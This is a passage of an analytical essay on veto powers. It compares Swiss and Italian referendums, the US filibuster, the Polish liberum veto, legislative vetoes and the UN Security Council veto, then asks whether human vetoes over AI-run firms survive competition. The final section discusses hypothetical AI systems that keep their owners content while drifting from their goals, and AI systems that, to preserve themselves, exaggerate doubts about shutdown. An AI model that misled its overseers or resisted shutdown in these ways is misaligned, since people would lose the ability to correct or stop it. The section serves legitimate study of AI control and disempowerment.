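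Campaigners still depend on parliament to carry out many of the initiatives they win. In 2014 Swiss voters narrowly approved yearly quotas on immigration. Parliament did not want to break the free movement agreement with the European Union, so in 2016 it passed a law without quotas. The law mainly required employers hiring in some occupations to tell job centres about vacancies first.

### The Italian abrogative referendum

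Article 75 of Italy's constitution lets 500,000 voters, or five regional councils, demand a vote on repealing all or part of a law. Unlike most Swiss challenges, these votes concern laws already in force. The article excludes laws on taxes and budgets, amnesties and pardons, and the ratification of treaties. Repeal requires a majority of the votes cast and a turnout of more than half the electorate.

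Italy's constitution gave voters the right to repeal laws by referendum when it took effect in 1948, but parliament did not pass the law needed to hold one until 1970. It acted then because Catholic politicians wanted a chance to repeal the new divorce law. For 22 years, Italians could not use their veto because parliament, which the veto was meant to check, had not written the procedure.

Italy's Constitutional Court examines each question before the vote. In 1978 it added several unwritten limits. A question must concern a single coherent matter, so that voters don't have to give one answer to unrelated issues, and it may not repeal a law that the constitution requires. In 2022 the Court refused a question on assisted dying that more than a million people had signed, because repeal would have left human life without the minimum protection the constitution demands.

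| Period | Questions put to voters | Questions with enough turnout | Laws or provisions repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 38 | 35 | 19 |
| 1997–2025 | 39 | 4 | 4 |

In Italy's first repeal vote, in 1974, 88 per cent of the electorate took part and 59 per cent of voters chose to keep the divorce law. The only successful repeal votes since 1995 came in June 2011, when voters struck down four measures, including plans for nuclear power a few months after the Fukushima accident. In June 2025, Italians voted on four questions about employment law and one about citizenship. Nearly nine in ten voters wanted to repeal the employment rules, but all five questions failed because turnout, at about 30 per cent, was too low.

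Italians voted again in March 2026, but on a constitutional reform of the judiciary. Open's *Referendum giustizia, perché non serve il quorum?* (2026) explains that this kind of referendum has no turnout threshold. It takes place before the reform becomes law, and can be held only if parliament passed the reform with less than a two-thirds majority.

### Winning by staying at home

The turnout threshold gives supporters of a law a reason not to vote. Suppose 40 out of 100 eligible voters never vote, 35 want repeal and 25 want to keep the law. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 60 per cent and repeal wins by 35 to 25. If ten of the law's supporters stay at home, only 50 people vote, which is short of the required majority of the electorate, so the law survives.

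Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026) attributes the failure of most of these referendums to this deliberate abstention and the high threshold. Before a vote on electoral reform in 1991, the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi suggested that people go to the beach, but 62.5 per cent voted and the reform passed. In 2005 Cardinal Camillo Ruini urged Catholics to stay away from a vote on fertility treatment, and turnout was about 26 per cent. In June 2025 the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went to a polling station but did not take the ballot papers.

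The turnout threshold means that anyone who stays at home helps to keep the law, whatever their reason. It has also become harder to reach as fewer Italians vote. Only 64 per cent voted in the 2022 general election, so a campaign for repeal would need nearly four-fifths as many people to turn out.

Swiss federal votes had an average turnout of 49.7 per cent in the five years to March 2024, so Italy's turnout threshold would have invalidated many of them. Opponents of repeal would gain nothing by abstaining if repeal instead needed a majority of votes and the support of, say, a quarter of the electorate. In 2016 Italy's government proposed a milder change, lowering the turnout threshold for questions with 800,000 signatures, but it was part of a larger constitutional reform that voters rejected.

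### Writing a law by deleting words

Because Italians can repeal part of a law, campaigners can choose deletions that make the rest say something new. The citizenship question of 2025 is a good example. The existing law allowed naturalisation in these two cases, among others:

- an adult foreigner "adopted by an Italian citizen" who has lived in Italy for at least five years "after the adoption"
- a foreigner who has lived in Italy for at least ten years

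The proposal was to delete the words in quotation marks and the whole of the second case, which would have allowed any adult foreigner to apply for citizenship after five years. Repealing the ten-year rule alone could not have achieved this, because it would have removed the ordinary route to citizenship.

The method's most important use came in 1993. Candidates for the Italian Senate stood in single-member districts but needed 65 per cent of the vote to win one outright. Hardly anyone achieved this, so proportional representation decided almost all the seats. Campaigners led by Mario Segni proposed to delete the 65 per cent condition, so that the candidate with the most votes would win in 238 of the 315 seats. Nearly 83 per cent of voters agreed, and parliament then wrote new electoral laws for both chambers on similar lines.

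Italian lawyers call such referendums manipulative. The Court has encouraged them for electoral laws. Since Italy must always be able to elect a parliament, the Court admits a question on an electoral law only if the remaining text works immediately, so campaigners have to produce a complete electoral system by deleting words. On other subjects the Court has been stricter. In 2017 it refused a question from the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union federation, on the right of unfairly dismissed workers to get their jobs back. The question would have deleted words so that a five-employee threshold for farms applied to all employers. The Court held that this would create a new rule, which is a job for parliament.

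The method gives directive power to the people who draft the question. Everyone else can still only accept or reject a proposal, though it comes from a committee of campaigners instead of parliament. Most Swiss voters are in the same position when they vote on an initiative. In practice, when an electorate can propose, several groups compete to make proposals, and voters gain from this because parliament no longer decides alone what comes to a vote.

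### When parliament brings a law back

In April 1993, during a major corruption scandal, 90 per cent of Italian voters voted to end the state's regular funding of political parties. That December, parliament passed a law that reimbursed parties for election expenses. Later laws made the reimbursements much more generous. Italy's Court of Auditors found that between 1994 and 2008 parties received about €2.25 billion, roughly four times the spending they had documented. Parliament began to phase out the payments only in 2013. Voters also abolished the ministry of agriculture in 1993, and parliament created a ministry of agricultural resources the same year.

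In 2012 Italy's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament may not restore what voters have repealed, in form or in substance, unless political or factual circumstances have changed. In June 2011 voters had repealed rules that pushed councils to open local services such as water and transport to private companies. In August, less than a month after the repeal took effect, the government reintroduced most of the same rules by decree, leaving out water. Several regions sued, and the Court struck the new rules down.

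Veto holders need protection against repeated proposals, and the ruling gives Italian voters some. But the Court didn't say how long the ban lasts or how much has to change before it ends, and a new election might well be enough. A party funding scheme with a different name and purpose would be harder to challenge than a near copy of the old one.

Parliament can also concede before the vote and reverse the concession later. In 2017 the CGIL secured a referendum on vouchers that employers used to pay for casual work. The government abolished the vouchers in March, which cancelled the vote planned for May, and in June parliament created a new scheme for casual work. Neidhart's mechanism exists in Italy too, but voters gain less from a concession if parliament can withdraw it once the threat of a referendum has passed.

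Swiss parliaments can also reintroduce a rejected measure, and no court will stop them. But the new version usually has to win over some of the old one's opponents, because voters can challenge it again and no one can defeat the challenge by abstaining.

### Whole laws and parts of laws

Swiss voters must accept or reject a law as parliament wrote it, which makes it easier for parliament to bundle measures together. In 2017 they rejected a corporate tax reform in February and a pension reform in September. Parliament then combined a new corporate tax reform with about 2 billion francs a year of extra money for pensions, and in 2019 two-thirds of voters accepted the package. Some may have seen it as a fair compromise, but people who wanted only one half could not vote for it separately.

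Italians can choose which part of a law to remove, much like an item veto used after the law has passed. In both countries, however, the requirement to stick to a single subject is stricter for citizens than for parliament. The Swiss parliament has declared initiatives invalid for combining separate subjects, including one in 1995 that would have cut military spending and used part of the money for social policy and peace work. It judges its own laws much more leniently, and Swiss courts can't annul a federal law for mixing subjects. Italy's Constitutional Court rejects referendum questions that mix subjects, although an ordinary Italian law may contain hundreds of unrelated provisions.

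When Swiss voters reject a new law, the existing law usually stays in place, so they can see what they will get. An Italian repeal removes a law already in force, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that this doesn't bring back the earlier law. More than a million people had signed a request to repeal the 2005 electoral law, hoping to restore the previous one. The Court rejected the request, partly because the repeal would have left Italy with no usable electoral law.

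### Who understands the question, and who asks it?

Swiss voters receive a booklet with the text of each proposal and arguments from both sides, but they depend on the government for many of the facts. In 2016 they rejected an initiative on the taxation of married couples by 50.8 per cent to 49.2. The government had told them that about 80,000 two-income couples paid more tax than they would if unmarried. The real figure was about 454,000, and in 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote, which it had never done to a federal vote before. (When the same party tried again with a new initiative in November 2026, 58.9 per cent of voters rejected it.)

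Many voters don't study the details. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026*, a survey of 3,305 voters, found that decisions in the June votes closely followed people's basic political attitudes, values and trust in institutions. Such voters can still vote in line with their interests. Arthur Lupia surveyed Californians who had voted on five competing insurance measures in 1988. People who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like people who knew a great deal. A veto holder can use this shortcut only if someone with known interests takes a public position.

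An Italian ballot is often harder to understand, because it lists articles, subsections and words to delete, and a "yes" is a vote against the law. The number of questions can also be a burden. In June 1995 Italians had to answer twelve on one day, and several concerned limits on the television business of Silvio Berlusconi, whose channels campaigned against them. The wording can be made clearer, as it was for the constitutional vote of March 2026. Campaigners filed 546,463 signatures before that vote, and Italy's highest appeal court rewrote the question to name the articles the reform would change, according to Diritto.it's *Referendum giustizia, la Cassazione riformula il quesito*.

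Any Swiss voter may start a challenge, and ch.ch's official guide, *How is a referendum launched?*, notes that groups from opposing political camps can collect signatures against the same law. A law can therefore fail because it goes too far for some voters and not far enough for others. In both countries, parties, unions and other organisations usually lead the challenges, since they have the members and money to collect signatures quickly. Even they sometimes fail. Année Politique Suisse's *Übersicht Referenden 2020* describes two attempts that fell short of 50,000 signatures that year, one against the Covid-19 contact-tracing system and one against a new benefit for older unemployed people. Members of parliament from the Swiss People's Party, the largest party in the country, organised the second.

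## Do minority vetoes last once others find them costly?

Swiss and Italian voters strike down laws by majority vote. A minority veto, by contrast, lets a smaller group stop what most people want, so the majority has a reason to get rid of it that grows stronger with each use. The US Senate has had such a veto, the filibuster, since the nineteenth century and has cut it back several times.

### The filibuster

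The Senate passes bills by simple majority, but it can't vote on a bill while senators are still debating it. Senators filibuster by prolonging debate to prevent a vote. The Constitution doesn't mention the practice. In 1806 the Senate tidied up its rules and dropped the procedure that had let a majority end debate. The political scientist Sarah Binder told a Senate committee in *The history of the filibuster* that the filibuster was "created by mistake".

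In 1917, shortly before the United States entered the First World War, eleven senators blocked a bill to arm merchant ships. After a public outcry, the Senate adopted a cloture rule, which let two-thirds of the senators voting end a debate. According to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*, the Senate ended debate this way only five times in the next four decades. Southern senators filibustered civil rights bills, including bills against lynching, and the Senate did not overcome a filibuster to pass a major civil rights bill until 1964.

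In 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold to three-fifths of all its members, which is 60 when every seat is filled. Absent senators count in the total, so the majority needs 60 votes even if the 41 objectors stay at home. A new system in the 1970s also let senators block a vote without holding the floor. The political scientist Gregory Wawro testified that filibusters were infrequent between 1917 and 1975. By the Senate's count, senators filed 7 cloture motions in 1969–70 and 336 in 2021–22, though many of the later ones concerned nominees whom a majority could confirm anyway.

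Budget bills can avoid the filibuster through reconciliation, a procedure dating from 1974 that lets a simple majority pass changes to spending and taxes. Only provisions with a clear effect on the budget qualify. In June 2026 Republicans tried to attach the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to prove their citizenship, to a reconciliation bill that funded immigration enforcement. The amendment needed 60 votes and failed 48 to 50, as Democracy Docket's *Senate rejects yet another GOP push to revive SAVE America Act* (2026) reports.

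### How 51 senators can overrule a rule that requires 60

On paper, the filibuster protects itself. The Senate's Rule XXII requires two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the Senate's own rules. But a majority can leave the text alone and change what it means. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes how Republicans did this in September 2025:

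1. A cloture vote got a majority but fell short of 60. The majority leader, John Thune, voted no, because only a senator on the winning side may ask for a second vote.
2. The Senate agreed to vote again. Its rules allow no debate at this stage.
3. Thune claimed that a simple majority was enough for cloture. The presiding officer ruled that he was wrong.
4. Thune appealed. Nobody could filibuster the appeal, because it arose during a step that allows no debate. A majority overturned the ruling, and its decision became a binding precedent.

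Senators call this the nuclear option. Democrats used it in 2013 and Republicans have used it since.

| Date | What changed | Votes for the old rule | Votes for the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | A majority can end debate on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court | 48 | 52 |
| April 2017 | The same applies to the Supreme Court | 48 | 52 |
| April 2019 | Debate after cloture falls from 30 hours to 2 for most executive nominees | 48 | 51 |
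| April 2019 | The same applies to district judges | 48 | 51 |
| September 2025 | A majority can end debate on a resolution to consider lower-level executive nominees as a group | 45 | 53 |
| September 2025 | A majority can end debate on the group itself | 47 | 52 |

Few senators broke with their party. Three Democrats opposed the 2013 change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats invoke ‘nuclear option’ on filibuster* (2013). LegBranch's *Republicans go nuclear* names two Republicans who voted against the 2019 changes for executive nominees. Mitch McConnell, who led the Republican minority in 2013, tried to reverse the Democrats' precedent minutes after they set it. In 2017, as majority leader, he cited that precedent as grounds for the next change.

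The minority's heavier use of its remaining powers helped bring about the 2025 change in procedure. Before 2013, the Senate confirmed the vast majority of nominees without a recorded vote. By 2023–24 the share had fallen to 37 per cent, and in the first nine months of 2025 it was zero. Any senator could insist on a separate vote for each nominee, and the minority was doing so every time. Under the new procedure, the Senate confirmed the first group of 48 nominees in one vote.

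### Why the filibuster on bills is still there

The Senate still needs sixty votes to end debate on most bills, although presidents and leaders of both parties have tried to change this. In January 2022 the Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, proposed an exception for a voting rights bill, and two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, voted with the Republicans to defeat the proposal. President Trump spent much of 2026 pressing Republicans to end the filibuster to pass the SAVE America Act. In July he demanded that the Senate cancel its August break until it passed the bill, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump demands Senate cancel August break* (2026). The Republicans' leader, John Thune, repeatedly replied that he didn't have the votes.

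The Democrats then won the midterm elections and will hold 56 seats from January 2027. On 1 December they re-elected Schumer as their leader by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the 60-vote rule. The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised—by Chuck Schumer* reports that Schumer promised to begin long discussions of the filibuster very soon, but did not promise any particular change. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, expects no decision before the 2028 election, because Trump can veto Democratic bills until January 2029.

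Suppose ending the filibuster would let the majority party pass bills worth 10 to it, but there is an even chance that the other party will later take over and pass bills that harm the first party by 12. Ending the filibuster is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the first party. If a hostile president would veto nine-tenths of that party's programme, the gain falls to 1 and ending the filibuster is worth 1 − 6 = −5. Some Democrats would still end it now. The New Republic's *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* argues that the change would look less like a power grab under a Republican president.

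Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed a milder reform. They would keep the 60-vote threshold but cut the debate that follows cloture from 30 hours to 12, and let bills with support from both parties pass by simple majority. They need 67 votes because they want to amend the written rules, while abolishing the filibuster by precedent would take 51.

Defenders of the filibuster argue that it encourages debate and gives the minority party some power, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026). Former vice president Mike Pence also claims that it reflects what the founders intended, but Binder's history contradicts him. Some senators have changed their minds after losing power. John Fetterman, a Democrat who campaigned in 2022 to end the filibuster, wrote in July 2026 that he now recognised its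 importance, according to *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* (Cole, 2026).

Van Hollen calls it undemocratic for 41 senators to block the majority. Senators from the 21 smallest states could do so while representing about 11 per cent of Americans. But these states elect senators from both parties, so a real blocking group usually represents far more people. In an interview published as RealClearPolitics' *Van Hollen* (2026), he suggested a return to the "talking filibuster", which would keep the veto but make it harder to use by requiring objectors to hold the floor.

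Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains how the sixty-vote threshold causes gridlock. Suppose the middle senator wants policy at 55 and the senator who would cast the sixtieth vote for an increase wants it at 40. If policy is at 45, the middle senator would like to raise it, but the senator at 40 refuses, and a majority would oppose lowering it. Every policy between 40 and 55 is stuck in this way, whereas under majority rule all of them would move to 55.

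It is less clear how much gridlock the filibuster causes. Binder found in 2014 that Congress at times deadlocked on three-quarters of the most prominent issues, but divided government and party polarisation contribute to this too. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee studied the majority parties' priorities since 1985. Even parties that controlled both chambers and the presidency often failed to enact theirs, and disagreement within the party caused more of these failures than the filibuster did. The SAVE America Act amendment, which lacked a simple majority, fits that finding. But leaders may never adopt a priority that could not get 60 votes, so a count of failures probably understates the filibuster's effect.

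### The liberum veto

Poland–Lithuania gave every deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, a veto that no majority could override, known as the liberum veto, or free veto. The Sejm had long tried to decide by general agreement, and deputies treated all the laws of a session as a single package. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let the session continue beyond its six-week limit and left. The other deputies accepted his objection as valid, so everything they had agreed during those weeks lapsed.

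Over time, deputies used the veto earlier in a session. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its scheduled end, and in 1688 a session ended before it had chosen a speaker. About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws. Under Augustus III, who reigned for thirty years until 1763, only one session passed any.

A foreign government that wanted to stop a Polish law needed to bribe only one deputy. As with the Roman tribunes, having more people with a veto made it easier to find a willing one. If each of about 170 deputies had a 1 per cent chance of being willing to wreck a session, the chance of finding at least one would be 82 per cent. Russia, Prussia and France paid to have sessions broken up. Polish magnates did too, and many of the deputies who objected were clients of a great family.

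Polish nobles could legally avoid the veto by forming a sworn league called a confederation, because a Sejm that met under one decided by majority. Reformers used this method in the 1760s, but Russia and Prussia made them abandon a plan to extend majority voting. In 1768, with Russian troops in the country, the Sejm declared the liberum veto a permanent law under Russia's guarantee. Another confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded a year later with the support of Polish opponents of the constitution, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

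Historians disagree about how far the veto caused this collapse. In the nineteenth century Michał Bobrzyński and others in Kraków blamed Poland's weak government, while Tadeusz Korzon and others in Warsaw pointed to the country's recovery in its last decades and blamed its neighbours. The wars of the 1650s had ruined much of Poland before broken sessions became routine, so the veto can't have started the decline, but it probably did a lot to prevent a recovery. In 1717 the Sejm limited the army to 24,000 men, and later sessions could not agree to pay for a larger one while neighbouring armies grew to many times that size. Russia's efforts to keep the veto also suggest it thought the veto mattered.

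### Calhoun's minority veto

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, admired the liberum veto. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he observed that Poland had required unanimity for two centuries, including the period of its greatest power. He also cited the Roman tribunes as an example.

Calhoun thought that any majority would sooner or later tax one part of the country for the benefit of another. He thought written limits on the majority's power would not prevent this, because the majority would also interpret those limits. The Senate's treatment of Rule XXII supports him here. He therefore wanted each major interest to have a veto over making laws or carrying them out, and he called agreement among all these interests the "concurrent majority". He argued that the threat of paralysis would push them to compromise, much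 as jurors who must be unanimous usually reach a verdict.

South Carolina tried a form of minority veto in 1832, when it declared two federal tariffs void within its borders. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force, Congress lowered the tariffs, and the state backed down.

Calhoun most wanted to protect slavery, which he had defended in the Senate in 1837 as "a positive good". More than half the people of South Carolina were slaves in the 1850 census, and his system gave them no veto. A veto over new laws would have done little for them anyway, because their complaint was about existing laws. A minority veto protects whatever its holders value, and it works best for those who already have what they want. Opponents of slavery sometimes used similar arguments, as when Wisconsin's highest court in the 1850s declared the federal law on returning escaped slaves invalid.

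### INS v. Chadha

From 1932 the US Congress often gave the executive a power and kept the right to block particular uses of it. One or both houses could do this by resolution, without the president's signature. By 1983 nearly 200 laws contained such a "legislative veto".

One legislative veto let either house of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision not to deport someone. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his student visa ran out, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. In December 1975 the House cancelled this decision and five others, from a list of about 340, without debate or a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that the House had in effect made law, which requires the approval of both houses and a chance for the president to veto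 it.

The Court struck down the legislative veto but left the executive's power in place. Congress can now block a decision or take the power back only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Justice Byron White objected in his dissent that Congress had relied on the legislative veto when it agreed to delegate so much power.

The law on national emergencies shows how much Congress lost. As passed in 1976, it let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed to override him.

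Some legislative vetoes survived informally because Congress controls federal spending. The political scientist Louis Fisher described a 1984 dispute in which the Reagan administration objected to a rule that NASA needed a committee's consent to exceed certain spending limits. The committee offered to repeal both the rule and NASA's permission to exceed the limits. NASA's administrator then agreed to keep asking informally for the committee's consent.

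### The Security Council veto

The absolute veto of the UN Security Council's five permanent members has seriously harmed other countries. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. A few days later, the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

The veto has nevertheless lasted since 1945. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so none of the five can lose the veto by amendment without agreeing to it. They also had the power to insist on the veto from the start. When smaller countries objected at the founding conference, the American delegate Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter to show them what rejecting the veto would do.

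Strength and legal protection usually go together, but three members help to show their separate effects. Britain and France are much weaker than they were in 1945 and still have their vetoes, which suggests that legal protection is enough by itself. However, neither has used its veto since 1989, so others have had little reason to challenge it. In 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35 to recognise the government in Beijing, rather than the one in Taiwan, as China's representative. The Assembly treated this as a question of who represented an existing member, so the government in Taiwan lost its seat without a Charter amendment and had no chance to veto the decision.

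Strong countries can also get round the veto by acting without the Council. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without asking for a resolution that Russia and China would have blocked.

### What the surviving vetoes have in common

| Veto | Who can end it | What its holders can do in return | What one use costs others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filibuster on nominations | A Senate majority | Delay other business, and retaliate once in power | An empty post or lost time | Ended in 2013 and 2017 |
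| Filibuster on bills | A Senate majority | The same | A lost bill | Still in place |
| Liberum veto | A confederated Sejm, if Russia allowed it | Ask Russia for help | A whole session's laws | Abolished in 1791 |
| Legislative veto | The Supreme Court | Withhold money or powers | One executive decision | Struck down in 1983, but partly survives |
| Security Council veto | UN members, including all five holders | Defy the UN, or fight | Sometimes, any UN action against a war | Still in place |

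People burdened by a veto have a motive to end it, but the size of the burden does not determine whether they succeed. The Security Council veto can impose a far greater burden than the legislative veto did, and it has lasted because its holders must agree to its removal and are dangerous to defy. Congress had no say in the Court's ruling against the legislative veto, but it could still make NASA ask for its consent because it controlled NASA's budget. A veto holder that can neither block the veto's removal nor punish defiance depends on those it obstructs staying patient and not losing ground to competitors who face no veto.

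The filibuster on bills seems to be an exception, because it has survived even though 51 senators could end it at any time. It has lasted largely because each party expects to be in the minority again and need it. A veto-only arrangement lacks this protection, because a permanent proposer never expects to need the veto.

A veto holder in that position can try to keep its veto by rarely using it. Britain and France have done this for more than three decades, while the Senate minority of 2025 demanded a separate vote on every nominee and lost that right for most of them. But a veto holder that refuses a proposal only when others lose little by it has to accept the proposals they care about most.

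## Would a human veto over AI-run institutions survive competition?

Competition can remove a human veto even if no one sets out to abolish it. If firms that let people refuse an AI system's plans grow more slowly than firms that don't, the slower firms may lose their customers, or their owners may drop the veto to keep up. Gideon Futerman makes this argument in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a post that summarises an early draft of a paper and asks for criticism.

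He assumes a favourable case in which developers know how to build even very powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and don't try to prevent it, and the systems do at least roughly what the people in charge of them want. Many organisations run by such systems compete hard with each other. If one of them shuts down its AI, people have to take over, and they will run the organisation worse than AI systems run its rivals. Even a milder use of the veto, to bring the organisation closer to what its owners want, may make it less competitive. The owners may then learn never to use their veto, so that it exists only on paper. If they remain willing to use it, their organisations lose out to fully automated ones.

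Whether competing firms remove a veto or keep it unused probably depends on when it puts them at a disadvantage. An off switch does so only when somebody presses it, so a board can keep one for decades and never touch it. Schulman's leash, under which the AI has to ask before it acts, takes time on every request, even if the human approves them all. A firm falls behind just by keeping a leash, so it is more likely to remove the leash than to leave it unused.

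### How much growth does a veto cost?

GideonF does not estimate how much a veto would hold an organisation back, and his conclusion depends on this. Suppose two organisations start at the same size, and the one without a veto grows by 20 per cent a year while the one with a veto grows by 18 per cent. After 30 years, the one with the veto has 38 per cent of their combined size. If its rival grows by 30 per cent a year instead, it has only about 5 per cent. But if the veto sets it back once, by a tenth of its size, and the two then grow equally fast, its share stays at 47 per cent indefinitely.

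An organisation with 38 per cent can probably protect itself, while one with 5 per cent may not be able to. Yet at 18 per cent a year, both have grown to 143 times their original size. The one with 5 per cent is at risk only if relative size matters, for example because its rival can outbid it for land, electricity and computer chips, or buy more political influence.

The next table shows how approval could slow growth. It assumes that a firm would grow by 20 per cent a year without a veto, and that this growth comes from a long chain of steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. The AI takes a day to do each step, and a human approval takes another day.

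| Steps that need approval | Growth per year | Share after 30 years, against a rival with no veto |
|---|---|---|
| One in 50 | 19.6% | 47% |
| One in 10 | 18.0% | 38% |
| Every step | 9.5% | 6% |

A firm that needs human approval for everything ends up tiny compared with its rival, but one that needs it only for rare and serious matters does almost as well. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument in his 2025 reply to the gradual disempowerment paper. He thought people could let AI systems run everything and still decide what the profits are for. Their AI could then compete as hard as anyone else's, so keeping this kind of control would put them at almost no disadvantage.

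The reply is a good one, but the delay a veto causes may grow as AI gets faster. Suppose the AI takes a day for each step and a human approval also takes a day. Approving one step in 50 then adds 2 per cent to the total time. If the AI speeds up to an hour per step while an approval still takes a day, it adds 48 per cent. To limit the delay, people would have to require approval for a smaller share of steps as the AI sped up, and more decisions would take effect without anyone reading them.

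A veto can also make up for the growth it prevents by stopping mistakes. Suppose that one year in twenty, the AI makes an error that halves the firm. These errors lower the firm's average growth from 20 per cent to 17 per cent. If the veto itself lowers growth by 2 points, it must catch about two-thirds of the errors to be worth having. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, which would be far too few.

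A human veto helps a firm compete only when it stops errors that would hurt the firm itself. If an AI's plan makes money for the firm but harms its neighbours, refusing the plan is a pure loss to the firm. Competition is therefore most likely to remove the vetoes that protect outsiders, unless a court or regulator makes the firm pay for the harm.

### Has the veto lapsed, or does it deter?

As with presidents and Congress, if every proposal is approved, the veto may have lapsed or may still deter the proposer. It has lapsed, like the British monarch's, if the people or systems drafting proposals no longer have to worry about it, so it makes sense to look at the proposals themselves.

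In the original bargaining example, the offer falls from 60 to 40 if a veto holder who wants 30 replaces one who wants 40. If the veto has lapsed, the offer is 90 in both cases. An observer could therefore test whether a board's veto still works by checking whether an AI system's plans change when a stricter board takes office. This test works best on an AI with goals of its own, because an AI whose only goal is to please the board would change its plans even if the board had no veto.

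A board could test its veto more directly by rejecting a minor plan once a year and seeing whether the refusal stands, how long the firm takes to adjust, and whether the shareholders replace anyone over it. The test costs money, so a firm under pressure from its rivals has a reason to skip it, and after enough years without one, even the board may not know whether its veto still works.

### When refusal becomes too costly

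Shutting down AI may also become too harmful for reasons unrelated to competition. GideonF expects AI to become so involved in every part of life that shutting it down would be a catastrophe, and expects the world to become too complex for backup systems to replace it. People could keep the same legal right to refuse, but the reversion point (what happens if they refuse) would be far worse.

Suppose that when a board rejects its AI's yearly plan, people have to run the firm by hand for a month while the AI prepares another. At first the staff can manage 90 per cent of normal output, so a rejection loses the firm less than 1 per cent of the year's output. Ten years later, few of them remember how to do the work and they manage only 20 per cent, so a rejection loses it nearly 7 per cent. If a plan is worse for the board than it should be by 3 per cent of the year's output, the board will reject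 it at first but accept it ten years later.

Dependence on an AI weakens an off switch much more than it weakens a veto over single decisions. If the AI keeps running the firm under last year's plan after a refusal, the board loses only the improvements in the new one. A veto is therefore more likely to last if the existing arrangement can continue. This is harder when supply contracts and licences expire and the AI has to deal with them, because last year's plan may no longer work.

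A firm could also keep trained staff or a second supplier ready to take over. But it would have to pay for them even in years when it refused nothing, which would widen the growth gap with its rivals. A firm that cuts this spending keeps its formal veto and will probably look more efficient until it wants to refuse something.

GideonF also expects people who profit from the dependence to defend it. They may lobby for laws that entrench it, and people who first opposed a shutdown for financial reasons may come to oppose shutdowns on principle. A few self-interested people, or AI systems acting to preserve themselves, could exaggerate doubts about whether a shutdown is safe, so that the public never agrees on one. This part of his argument is more speculative, although industries have used doubt this way before.

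*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the wider thesis, raises the possibility that people could respond to such problems as they emerge. They could for many of them, but growing dependence is harder to handle because in the early years, when people could still refuse without losing much, there seems to be no reason to refuse.

### Would an aligned AI warn its owners?

The people who would lose their veto might also get good advice about it, and in 2021 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano argued online about whether that advice would protect them. Critch had described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other and gradually stop serving anyone. At first, each company's AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer,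 even if the AI warns that it will then serve the board less well. Every board wants the others to stop cutting meetings, but none is willing to stop first.

Christiano objected that this could happen only if the AI systems were badly misaligned. An AI that really worked for its board would explain to the members where things were heading. He thought an AI that kept them happy from day to day while drifting further from what they wanted would be a central example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. He also asked why an aligned company couldn't be just as automated and efficient as the others and still hand its profits to its shareholders.

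He thought that looking after human values would cost very little. In his example, most owners save 99 per cent of their income and one saves only 95 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, that each board knowingly accepts a little less of it to keep up, and that the failure is in the bargaining between companies. He agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values early could pull ahead quickly.

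Christiano's objection works well for boards that don't know what is happening to them, but less well for boards that know and would bankrupt their companies by acting. A perfect adviser might truthfully tell a board that everyone would be better off if all companies kept their vetoes, but that the company will go bankrupt if it is the only one to do so. Whether the board can act on this advice depends on the size of the growth gap, which is what Critch and Christiano really disagreed about. A company can keep its veto for a very long time if the gap is as small as those in Christiano's savings example, but not if it is 12 points a year.

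*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the disempowerment thesis, also questions whether people should want to keep such decisions. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an aligned AI could do much better. Handing decisions over might increase people's effective control, it says, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. This is persuasive for decisions where human review mostly adds delay and errors. But it assumes the AI is aligned, and a veto is most useful to people who aren't sure of that, because it lets them refuse if the AI turns out to be misaligned.

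### Agreements and laws

If all competitors kept a veto, none would fall behind the others because of it. GideonF accepts that people could live with automated organisations indefinitely without being permanently disempowered, as long as they could still agree to shut the systems down. He worries that people will never be good enough at making such agreements. Each owner does best if the others use their vetoes while he doesn't, since he can then overtake them and use his own veto later.

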